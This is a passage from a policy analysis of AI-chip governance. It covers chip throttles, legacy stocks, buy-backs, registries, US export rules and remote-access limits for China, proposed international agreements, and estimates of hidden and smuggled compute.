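| Years after the start | Legacy share if new chips run at full speed | Legacy share if new chips run at a quarter of their speed |
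|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 percent | 72 percent |
| 2 | 15 percent | 42 percent |
| 3 | 5 percent | 19 percent |
| 4 | 2 percent | 6 percent |

Under these assumptions, throttled chips provide most of the world's computing power within two years, but only because companies buy so many of them. Total computing power still more than doubles in that time. If a limit on the number of chips kept the fleet from growing, throttled chips could only replace retired legacy chips, and the legacy share would fall much more slowly.

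A regulator who knows when a party bought its chips should use those dates instead of the world average. Epoch AI's figures suggest that Nvidia sold about 0.9 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2023, 2.7 million in 2024 and 0.7 million in 2025. If the company in the worked example bought its 40,000 H100s in the same proportions, and each lasts five years, about 31,000 would still be running at the end of 2028 and 6,500 at the end of 2029. The number of throttled chips allowed under the ceiling would rise from 240,000 to about 274,000 and then to 374,000, while the highest fleet rate would remain 100,000 H100e.

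### What a delay costs

When chip sales grow 2.5-fold a year and chip lifetimes stay the same, the stock of chips grows at the same rate. Delaying the throttle by a year therefore multiplies the legacy stock by 2.5, and delaying it by a month adds about 8 percent. The effect on inference could be larger. Epoch AI has begun to measure inference capacity with an index that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

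A secure throttle may take years to develop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the feasibility of 20 mechanisms for governing AI chips. One is on-chip metering, which counts the operations a chip performs and could stop the chip at a limit. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it. Wide enough deployment would take another four years. Ansari classifies metering as still requiring research and development, and cites another assessment that found no working prototypes.

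A fixed cap on speed is simpler than a meter, and manufacturers have produced slower chips in much less time than a meter would take to develop. In October 2023 the United States banned exports of the A800 and H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, and Nvidia began shipping the slower H20 in February 2024. But Nvidia did not have to design the H20 to stop owners from removing the limit. A throttle that did so would probably take longer to develop, perhaps as long as a meter.

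The next table applies these lead times, assuming that the stock is 50 million H100e at the end of 2026 and continues to grow by a factor of 2.5 each year.

| Time until new chips have the throttle | Growth in the legacy stock | Legacy stock (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times | 68 million |
| 1 year | 2.5 times | 125 million |
| 18 months | 4 times | 200 million |
| 4 years | 39 times | 2 billion |

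The last row is probably too high. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output, and Epoch AI cautions that its rapid growth may not continue after 2026. Even so, a regulator who waits four years for a secure design could face a stock of chips without throttles many times the current one.

The regulator could reduce the delay by requiring a simple cap within months and a secure one later. It would then have to count chips with the simple cap at full speed unless it had good reason to believe their owners could not remove it. A simple cap still slows chips whose owners leave it in place, but it does not justify a larger allowance.

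An announcement could also increase the stock of unthrottled chips, because buyers would have a reason to order as many as possible before the deadline. Manufacturing capacity would limit this rush somewhat. A rule could discourage it by requiring chips sold after the announcement to accept a throttle later, or by excluding them from any compensation.

### Slowing legacy chips with firmware

The most direct remedy is an update that slows existing chips. In the appendixes to Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes that software and firmware updates could bring many of the essay's requirements to existing hardware, but accepts that robust, long-term solutions need later generations of chips. Ansari reaches a similar conclusion about metering. H100s already contain counters that track operations, memory access and power use, and a manufacturer could add logic that enforces a maximum. This is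 the cheapest of the three designs that Ansari compares, but also the weakest against a determined owner, because Nvidia built the counters for debugging and software can access them. Ansari recommends it for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud companies cooperate.

A few companies could slow most of the older chips' computing power by installing an update. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about 14 million of the 20 million H100e. If an update slowed all of their chips to a quarter of their speed and nobody else installed it, the legacy stock's total rate would fall by about 53 percent. The remaining 6 million or so H100e, spread across many owners, would run at full speed. About 10 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips that Chinese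 companies made, and American manufacturers and regulators could not count on updating the chips there.

In the worked example, an update that slowed the 40,000 H100s to 0.25 H100e each would reduce their combined rate to 10,000 H100e. Under the same ceiling, the company could then have 360,000 new throttled chips instead of 240,000. This allowance is risky because it depends on the update staying in place. Restoring full speed on a tenth of the legacy chips would put the fleet 3,000 H100e over the ceiling, and restoring it on all of them would put the fleet 30,000 H100e over. A regulator could avoid the problem by continuing to count updated chips at full speed, but then owners would gain nothing from installing the update voluntarily.

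An update is more useful to a party whose older chips already exceed the ceiling, because that party could keep more of its hardware. But OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Slowing all of it to a quarter of its speed would leave about 425,000 H100e, more than four times the ceiling in the example.

### Buying legacy chips back

A government could instead buy legacy chips and destroy them. Nvidia's average price for an H100 is about $25,000. At half that price, the 40,000 chips in the example would cost $500 million, but their owner would probably refuse that offer once new chips were slower. A buyer might pay $77,500 for an unused H100 and its share of a server, and at that price the total would be $3.1 billion. Used chips would be worth less, but the throttle would raise their price too. A government should therefore buy them before the throttle takes effect or fix the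 price in advance.

Current rents also suggest that owners would expect a high price. If Anthropic's payment of up to $15 billion a year covered only the roughly 300,000 H100e in Colossus 1, it would come to up to $50,000 a year per H100e. The true figure is lower because the payment also covers part of Colossus 2, but even at a quarter of that rate, an owner would make as much from a year's rent as from accepting an offer of $12,500 per H100e.

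A buy-back reduces the fleet rate only if the owner cannot replace what it sells. Under the ceiling in the example, selling one H100 frees room for four throttled chips, and the company's maximum rate stays the same. The payment would then mostly help the company renew its equipment. Buying chips back makes more sense when an owner is above its ceiling, or when the government lowers the ceiling by the amount it buys.

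### Registering, moving and counting legacy chips

A register would list the model, serial number, owner and location of each legacy chip, and owners would report every sale. Ansari lists such registries among the elements of a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a worldwide pause on AI computing. Registration does not slow any chip, but other remedies depend on it, because a government cannot update, buy or count chips without knowing who has them.

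A count of older chips would have to start from manufacturers' own sales records, because public estimates would be a poor check on whether owners had registered all their chips. The ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* typically span a factor of two, because companies rarely publish exact figures. Jensen Huang said that Nvidia had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 2.54 million. The difference equals more than a million H100e, over ten times the ceiling in the example.

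Owners could also move registered chips to monitored sites, which would limit how many they hold elsewhere. The chips would still run at full speed, but each move would temporarily take them out of service. In May 2025 the cloud company CoreWeave needed about three months to install new hardware, though by the end of that year it needed only weeks. Many legacy chips are already in large data centres, where sending inspectors would be easier than moving the chips.

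Counting older chips against the ceiling is the only one of these remedies that requires no purchase or change to the chips, and it can begin as soon as the register exists. As with throttled chips, the count should use the rates the chips actually deliver, which can differ a lot from their peak speed. Epoch AI's two growth figures imply that the capacity to run AI agents per H100e of arithmetic rose by nearly 80 percent in a single year.

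The rule must also specify when a legacy chip stops counting. If the owner's report were enough, a company could report old H100s as retired, keep them running and add throttled chips in their place. For every 1,000 H100s it falsely reported as retired, its fleet would exceed the ceiling by 1,000 H100e. A regulator should remove a chip from a party's total only after an inspector confirms that the chip was destroyed or another party registers as its owner.

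## Limiting how many chips a party can buy or rent

A register records how many chips each party has but does not stop that number from growing. To limit growth, a government can cap how many chips a party buys each year, how many it holds, or the total computing power of those it holds.

A limit on yearly purchases is the easiest to enforce, because officials only have to watch new sales. The stock keeps growing, however, until as many chips wear out each year as the party buys. If every chip lasts *m* years, a party that buys *P* chips a year ends up with *P* × *m*. In the worked example, the ceiling of 100,000 H100e leaves room for 400,000 throttled chips once all the legacy chips have retired. With a five-year life, that corresponds to 80,000 purchases a year. If the company starts in 2027, its fleet develops like this:

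| End of year | Throttled chips | Legacy H100s still running | Highest fleet rate (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 80,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| 2028 | 160,000 | 31,000 | 71,000 |
| 2029 | 240,000 | 6,500 | 66,500 |
| 2030 | 320,000 | 0 | 80,000 |
| 2031 | 400,000 | 0 | 100,000 |

The fleet stays within the ceiling only because of the assumed chip lifetime. If throttled chips last seven years, the stock levels off above the ceiling, at 560,000 chips (140,000 H100e), even though the company never breaks the purchase rule.

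A limit on the number of chips held avoids this problem but doesn't account for how fast the chips are. The company's permitted fleet contains 280,000 chips. If the rule counted only chips, the company could replace its throttled chips with second-hand H100s and reach 280,000 H100e.

A limit on total computing power counts each chip according to its rated speed. This type of limit is the best match for a fleet ceiling, provided that the rated speeds are close to what the chips deliver. In the example, the limit is about 1.58 billion TPP.

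US export rules are the main real test of such limits. They began with tests of individual chips, and officials added limits on quantity later:

| Rule | Test for each chip | Limit on quantity |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP and speed of links to other chips | None |
| October 2023 | TPP and performance density | None |
| January 2025, never enforced | As in 2023 | 790 million TPP for most countries over three years |
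| January 2026 | TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s | Shipments to China at most half of US shipments |
| November 2026 | As before | 12 million TPP of remote access per data centre |

None of the limits that took effect covers everything a buyer holds.

### The 2022 and 2023 rules

The 2022 rule required a licence to sell a chip to China only if its TPP was at least 4,800 and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 had a link speed of exactly 600. Nvidia reduced this to 400 in a version called the A800, kept the same arithmetic performance, and sold the chip in China without a licence. It then made the H800, an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second and its TPP unchanged at about 15,800.

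Slower links probably hurt training more than inference, so a Chinese company that bought H800s for inference lost little.

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the test for link speed. It required a licence for any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, which covered the A800 and H800. It also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimetres

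The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. Only silicon made with transistors of roughly the 16-nanometre generation or later counts toward the area, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon. Chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 need a licence if their density is 5.92 or more. Chips with somewhat lower values could go to China after the exporter notified the government.

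Officials added the density test because buyers could combine many weaker chips. With a TPP threshold alone, Nvidia could have divided the H100's design into four smaller chips, each below 4,800, and a buyer could have put all four on one board. The density test would cover these chips because each would have as much computing power per square millimetre as the H100.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density | Licence needed under the 2023 rule |
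|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes |
| A quarter of an H100 (hypothetical) | 3,958 | 204 | 19.4 | Yes |
| A tenth of an H100 (hypothetical) | 1,583 | 81 | 19.4 | No |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |

The hypothetical tenth of an H100 passes because its TPP is just under 1,600. A buyer would need ten of them to match one H100, and because each needs its own memory and connections, the ten would cost more and run less efficiently than the single large chip. The H20 passes because it combines a low TPP with a die as large as the H100's, which puts it just below the limits on both measures.

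A cap of 0.25 H100e per chip, with no test of performance density, would allow a chip with a quarter of an H100's silicon and throughput. Four of these chips would use the same amount of silicon as one H100, so the cap would add some networking and packaging costs but would not raise the cost of the silicon. If the manufacturer had to use a full-sized die for every 0.25 H100e, four throttled chips would use four times as much silicon as one H100.

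The density test still doesn't limit how many chips a party can buy. A fleet's total TPP equals its average density times its total die area, and the rule limits only the density. To match one H100 with chips at a density of 3.2, a buyer needs about 4,900 square millimetres of silicon, or six times the H100's die area, and the ratio is the same for 100,000 H100s. Chinese companies bought large numbers of H20s, which passed the density test, until the US government required licences for them in 2025.

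### Country allocations

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere. Eighteen close allies and partners could have imported as many as they wanted. The US would have kept its presumption of denying licences for China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Every other country would have received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

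An allocation in TPP has a clear advantage over a limit in chips, since a country that chose chips twice as fast would get half as many. But it counted imports over three years and ignored the chips a country already had. It also had large exceptions:

- A government that signed a technology agreement with the United States could double its country's allocation.
- A recipient could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, outside the allocation. Thirty such recipients would together import another 51,000 H100s every year.
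- A company with approved security could build up to about 320,000 H100e in one country by the end of 2027.
- An approved company based in the United States or a partner country could place up to 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country with an allocation, and up to 25 percent outside the partner countries altogether. American companies had to keep at least half at home.

Under the last exception, a cloud company with 2 million H100e could put 140,000 of them in one country, almost three times the country's own import allocation. The rule therefore limited small and unapproved buyers much more strictly than it limited the total computing power in a country.

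The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes protests from industry and from US partners and allies. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. No country ever reached its allocation, so the episode is evidence about the politics of such limits but not their effectiveness.

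### The 50 percent cap on shipments to China

The January 2026 rule moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is well within both limits. AMD's MI325X, which the rule also gives as an example, only just qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

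The rule then limits quantity by requiring the exporter to show that the total TPP shipped to China and Macau will be "no more than 50 percent of the aggregate TPP shipped to ..." who use the chips in the United States. The comparison covers "the same advanced computing commodities", which the exporter identifies by TPP, memory and other specifications. The US total includes shipments from the day the chip first went to commercial customers there until the date of the licence application.

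The rule's preamble describes the cap in terms of product shipped rather than TPP. The two measures give the same result for a single chip model, because every unit has the same TPP. They would differ if an exporter combined several models in one calculation, in which case TPP is the better measure.

A more important ambiguity is that the text gives a start and end date for US shipments but not for shipments to China. If the cap covers all exports of the chip to date, each new licence uses up part of the allowance. If it covers only the shipments in one application, an exporter could claim the full 50 percent each time. The preamble refers to "the aggregate shipments of the product", which supports the stricter reading, but a regulator who copies the clause should state the period for both sets of shipments.

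Even on the strict reading, the cap rises with US sales. If US customers have received 1 million H200s, exporters can send 500,000 to China. If US customers buy another 400,000, the allowance grows to 700,000 without anyone deciding to raise it. The allowance never falls, because the count includes every chip shipped since launch. If US owners later retire 400,000 of their H200s, China can keep 700,000, which is 70 percent of the 1 million still running in the United States.

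Each qualifying product also has its own allowance. If US customers had bought 200,000 MI325Xs as well, exporters could send China another 100,000 of those, with a combined speed of about 132,000 H100e. And the cap doesn't count computing power China gets in other ways, including from earlier purchases and Huawei's chips. A 50 percent cap therefore doesn't limit a country's total computing power.

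The ratio does have some advantages. US buyers now favour Blackwell chips, which exceed the TPP limit, so US sales of the H200 should slow and the allowance should stop growing. A chip made only for China, as the H20 was, would have no US sales and so an allowance of zero. A ratio is also easier to defend politically than a fixed number, because it expresses the aim of keeping China behind the United States.

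Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' specifications. The Bureau of Industry and Security lets the laboratory test a representative sample of each batch. Sampling is a reasonable way to detect a chip that is faster than declared, but it doesn't verify how many chips are exported. For the count, the bureau relies on the exporter's figures, which the bureau says it will routinely confirm.

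### What was approved and what arrived

The House Foreign Affairs Committee has published unusually detailed records of the licences. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Bureau of Industry and Security approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The approvals ran from December 2025 through May 2026 and covered chips from Nvidia and AMD. They included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

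If all 879,000 were H200s, they would add about 879,000 H100e, almost nine times the ceiling in the worked example. The number is also close to the CNAS estimate of what China could buy under the January rule, so officials may have approved about as much as the ratio allows. The requests could hardly have fit within that ratio. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold about 4.3 million H100s and H200s worldwide by the end of 2025, so half of the H200s shipped to US customers must be far fewer than 3.4 million.

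The entries are labeled "Approved, not shipped", as EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) points out, so they do not show how many chips were delivered. Later, in August, James (2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because the Chinese government would not approve large-scale imports, according to two unnamed people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

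AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that several large Chinese internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s. If "several" means five, these companies obtained roughly 50,000 chips, or 6 percent of the approved number. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending 25 October and had since stopped shipping them.

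These figures do not fit together well. At $25,000 each, Nvidia's average price for an H100, $2.4 billion would buy 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Nvidia may have recorded some sales in earlier quarters or may not yet have counted chips in storage as sold, or the report from Hong Kong may be too high. A regulator could not work out China's fleet rate from approvals, revenue or exports. US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so a chip in a warehouse there counts as exported even though it is idle.

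China's own policy kept chip imports far below what US licences allowed, so the 50 percent cap has had no real test.

### Rented chips

A limit on purchases has little effect on a party that can rent. In 2009 and again in 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to US export rules, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not import an H100 could lawfully use one in Malaysia.

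Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much capacity is available to rent, but the market is clearly large. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, and rented most of it. That is about 15 percent of all AI computing power that chip companies had sold by then. The idle capacity is surely much smaller, since rental prices rose in 2026, but a party could also outbid other renters for chips already in use. An extra 100,000 H100e, enough to double the permitted fleet in the worked example, is less than 4 percent of what those two companies used.

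The November 2026 rule closes part of this gap. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), an exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also applies if the data centre takes on such customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already serve them must obtain a licence within 90 days, by mid-February 2027. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says it wanted to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

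"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP at one data centre or across linked data centres. That is about 758 H100s, or about 3,000 of the throttled chips in the worked example. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

This rule limits the size of each cluster but not the number of clusters. A Chinese company could rent 758 H100s from each of 132 unrelated data centres, for a total of about 100,000. Training a large model across them would be very difficult, but inference divides easily among separate sites. It is unclear whether a customer who sends requests to all the sites has linked them. Managing 132 contracts and many small installations would be awkward and expensive, so the rule probably does restrict the largest users in practice. A rule intended to limit a customer's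 total would have to count everything the customer rents from all providers.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. The bureau considers these systems harmless, but they run on chips that can also run language models, and the companies with the largest recommender systems include some of China's main AI developers. Switching the chips to other work above the threshold would require a licence, but enforcing that requirement depends on someone noticing the switch.

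To limit diversion, the rule separately requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports.

A domestic limit on a company can avoid the problem by counting the chips it rents as well as those it buys. If the company in the worked example had its full 280,000 chips and also rented 50,000 H100s, its fleet rate would rise to 150,000 H100e. A limit on purchases alone would not cover that increase.

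### Agreements to limit chips worldwide

Export rules cannot limit the country that writes them, and they do not cover chips that a rival makes for itself. An agreement between states could cover both.

One option is to cap production. If factories may make chips with a combined speed of 2 million H100e a year and chips last five years, the world's stock will eventually settle at 10 million H100e. The existing stock would start well above that level, and as with a limit on purchases, reaching it would take years and depend on how long chips last. A production cap also does not determine who gets the chips.

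Production is easier to monitor than ownership because few factories can make advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes the H200 for Nvidia. Inspectors could count wafers, the discs of silicon from which factories cut chips. Performance density is more useful for this kind of limit than for an export rule. A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so if no chip may exceed a density of 3.2, one wafer can provide at most 226,000 TPP, or about 14 H100e. A quota of 7,000 wafers would then limit output to about 100,000 H100e, whatever the size of the chips. Real output would be lower because some silicon at the edge is wasted and some chips are defective. The calculation assumes that factories report every wafer and that the density test measures the chips' actual performance.

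A cap on TSMC alone would not limit Huawei's production, so China would have to take part. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that locates existing chips and tracks new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would combine sales records with mandatory reports, measurements of electricity use, inspections and information from whistleblowers.

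Governments would then consolidate the chips. No cluster outside monitored sites could have more than 16 H100e, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would initially have continuous physical access to the chips at the monitored sites, and the coalition would later develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips.

Consolidation makes chips easier to count and supervise but does not limit their number. The proposal sets no ceiling on how many H100e a monitored site can hold. A government could add one, and consolidation would make it much easier to enforce, because any large group of chips found outside the monitored sites would itself be a violation.

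A party could evade the 16-chip limit to some extent by splitting its chips into many small groups. The 40,000 legacy chips in the worked example would fill 2,500 groups of 16. Running them as one service would break the agreement, but inspectors would first have to discover that the groups were connected. Even if chips are throttled, the draft treaty's memory limit caps an unmonitored site at 16 chips if each has the H100's 80 gigabytes. If only speed counted, the site could hold 64 chips throttled to 0.25 H100e each.

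### Objections and replies

Chip manufacturers lose sales under any limit on quantity. They have much less reason to oppose a throttle alone, because customers would have to buy more chips to do the same work. Manufacturers will therefore probably fight the quantity limit much harder, and a legislature looking for a compromise may make the mistake of dropping that limit and keeping only the throttle.

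How much chip sellers lose from a limit depends on whether other customers would take the chips. While supply is short, Nvidia can sell the chips it cannot sell in China to someone else. The January 2026 rule allows for such a shortage by requiring exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay orders from US customers or divert factory capacity from them. Other buyers can make up for a limit on one country, but a worldwide production cap, or a ceiling on every large company, would leave no other customers to replace the lost sales. Governments may lose revenue too. The United States, for example, charges a 25 percent tariff on H200s that pass through the country on their way to China, so it collects less when fewer are sold.

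Critics of export limits also argue that they encourage the restricted country to make its own chips, which the exporter can neither throttle nor count. China's behaviour in 2026 partly supports this argument. It restricted imports of the H200 to reduce its dependence on US technology, even though its companies were short of computing power, and James says domestic chips have cornered the market. But the same events weaken the usual conclusion that looser limits would solve the problem, because China continued to favour its own manufacturers even when the United States loosened its limits. Perhaps the earlier restrictions had already convinced Chinese officials that they could not rely on American suppliers, in which case the damage is hard to undo. The effect is small in the short run because Huawei's output is limited, but it could be large over a decade, and only an agreement that includes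 Chinese factories would address it.

Sovereignty is the hardest of these problems for a worldwide system. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one government decide how much computing power most other countries could import, and it put some allies in a lower category than others. The November 2026 rule goes further in one respect, because it regulates whom a data centre in a third country may serve. The bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and new licence requirements. Defenders usually argue that a state may set conditions on the sale of its own technology, and that buyers who dislike them can go elsewhere. This argument is weaker when nobody else sells comparable chips. The fate of the AI Diffusion Rule also suggests that partners' objections matter.

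An agreement that also limited the United States would be easier for other countries to accept. Under the proposal by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each verify compliance independently. Other countries would be offered security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and would face sanctions if they refused. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead in AI, that inspections could leak sensitive information and that governments currently lack the will to sign, but they argue that racing to build superintelligence would be worse. A government that does not share that view has much less reason to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres, and would more likely settle for a limit it can administer at home.

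## Checking the chip count and allowing for chips that were missed

A limit on quantity works only if the regulator can count the chips. In the worked example, the company's 280,000 permitted chips add up to exactly its ceiling of 100,000 H100e, so any working chip that the regulator misses puts the company over the ceiling.

### Records from the factory to the data centre

The best place to start counting is the factory, because very few companies make advanced AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, TSMC produces almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that combines them with memory. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Each type of chip needs a known number of memory stacks, so memory and packaging records provide separate checks on a factory's reported output. Epoch AI already estimates how many wafers and how much packaging and memory the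 leading chip designers use. Production records omit chips from factories outside the system, such as Huawei's suppliers, and chips made before the records began. They also do not show who later owns a chip.

Sales records identify at least the first buyer. Epoch AI has no access to Nvidia's invoices, so it estimates the number of chips from revenue and average prices. It then divides the chips among the largest buyers using Nvidia's statements and analysts' estimates of each buyer's share. The largest buyers account for half of Nvidia's revenue and pay about 5 to 10 percent less per chip, so they get 3 to 6 percent more chips than the average price implies.

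A regulator with the invoices could skip these steps, but other gaps would remain. Nvidia often sells to companies that assemble servers, and it records the sale before the final customer has the chips. Nvidia's inventory at the end of 2025 was worth $21 billion. Roughly a quarter of the computing power of Nvidia's chips belongs to owners for whom Epoch AI has no full breakdown, probably mostly smaller cloud companies.

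Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a database that combines customs records of chips crossing borders with domestic production to estimate each country's computing power. But customs records are accurate only if shippers declare their goods accurately. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the shipper had falsely described the servers on the customs form.

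A registry misses chips that their owners do not register, and inspectors can count chips only at sites they know about. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) reports that US policymakers are also interested in location verification, which covers methods for determining where a chip physically is. These methods could show that a registered chip has moved but would help little with unregistered chips.

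Comparing two incomplete records can reveal a discrepancy that neither shows alone. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at the company's sites, according to reporting cited in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Inspectors can use the difference of about 50,000 chips to decide where to look, but it does not prove that anyone diverted them, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China.

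Companies can also report the computing power they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its capacity over time. It reports gigawatts rather than chips, so the size of its fleet remains uncertain. Reports of use can also miss idle or stored chips, which the owner could switch on later.

### Chips that no record covers

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They then ask how each task changes as a violation requires less computing power.

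Controlling known chips remains possible because inspectors monitor each chip separately and can, as a last resort, cut the power to a whole site. Tracking new chips is also still possible for now, since governments could halt production at any factory they cannot monitor. Finding hidden chips is the first of the three tasks to fail, because small facilities are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings. Yet existing proposals concentrate on controlling known chips. If tracking works, no new chips can join the hidden stock, so inspectors only have to find those that existed when the agreement began.

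Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how many chips could be hidden. They write that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips have a known owner. They attribute 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

These figures are in H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5 percent, which matches 1.12 million out of 20.2 million. The five largest American owners have 71 percent, or 14.3 million H100e. Adding Epoch AI's estimates for CoreWeave (852,000) and xAI (550,000) gives 15.7 million.

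The number of physical chips can be very different from the number of H100-equivalents (H100e). ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* lists China's legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD and its supply of Huawei chips. These total about 3.2 million chips but only 1.16 million H100e, mainly because nearly half are H20s. An inspector who expected to find 1.12 million chips in China would stop looking far too early.

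Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million H100e unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. It is ten times the ceiling in the worked example. The bound is also less secure than the word "traced" suggests, because Epoch AI assigned most chips to owners by estimated shares of revenue rather than by following individual chips. Knowing a chip's owner also does not reveal its location. The facilities Epoch AI has identified house only 15 percent of the total, although it looked only for large ones. A list of confirmed sites is therefore a minimum, which is why the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing systems as lower bounds.

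### Detection by facility size

How easily inspectors can find a facility depends mostly on its size. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's conclusions for facilities that nobody is deliberately hiding:

| Facility size | Approximate power | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Mostly works, mainly through satellite images |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Much harder, because the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel |
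| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign |

The evidence for the 10,000 figure is thin and comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that identifies data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They cannot rule out a deliberately hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though they consider the upper end difficult to conceal.

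Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to visit every one. Above 0.1 megawatts, the estimate is 10,000 to 30,000, and millions of other businesses use similar amounts of power.

These methods respond to power and building size, so the limit in H100e depends on the type of chip. According to Epoch AI, an H100 and its share of the surrounding equipment draw about 1.5 kilowatts, so 10 megawatts can run about 6,800 H100s. If a throttled chip draws as much as an H100, the same power supports only 1,700 H100e. A throttle therefore makes a hidden fleet with a given amount of computing power easier to detect. Newer unthrottled chips make it harder, since 10 megawatts of B200s would provide about 11,000 H100e.

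### How many chips smugglers have moved

Smuggling to China gives some idea of how large gaps in official records can be. Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100e reached China in violation of US export controls through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power but roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. One estimate starts with chips that left legal channels, according to indictments and news investigations. These cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Almost 90 percent of that comes from Megaspeed and from a criminal case against employees of the server maker Supermicro. Epoch AI reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China. It then scales the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gives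 a median of 530,000 H100e.

The other estimate starts with vendors inside China. Epoch AI multiplies their number (38 to 150 in 2024) by each one's yearly sales (about 200 to 12,000 chips), then adds an allowance for buyers who do not use these vendors. The median estimate is 700,000 H100e.

Most of the uncertainty in the estimate from known cases is about what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI assumes a median of 25 percent, based partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range of 10 to 80 percent. For the same known cases, a detection rate of 10 percent implies eight times as much smuggling as a rate of 80 percent.

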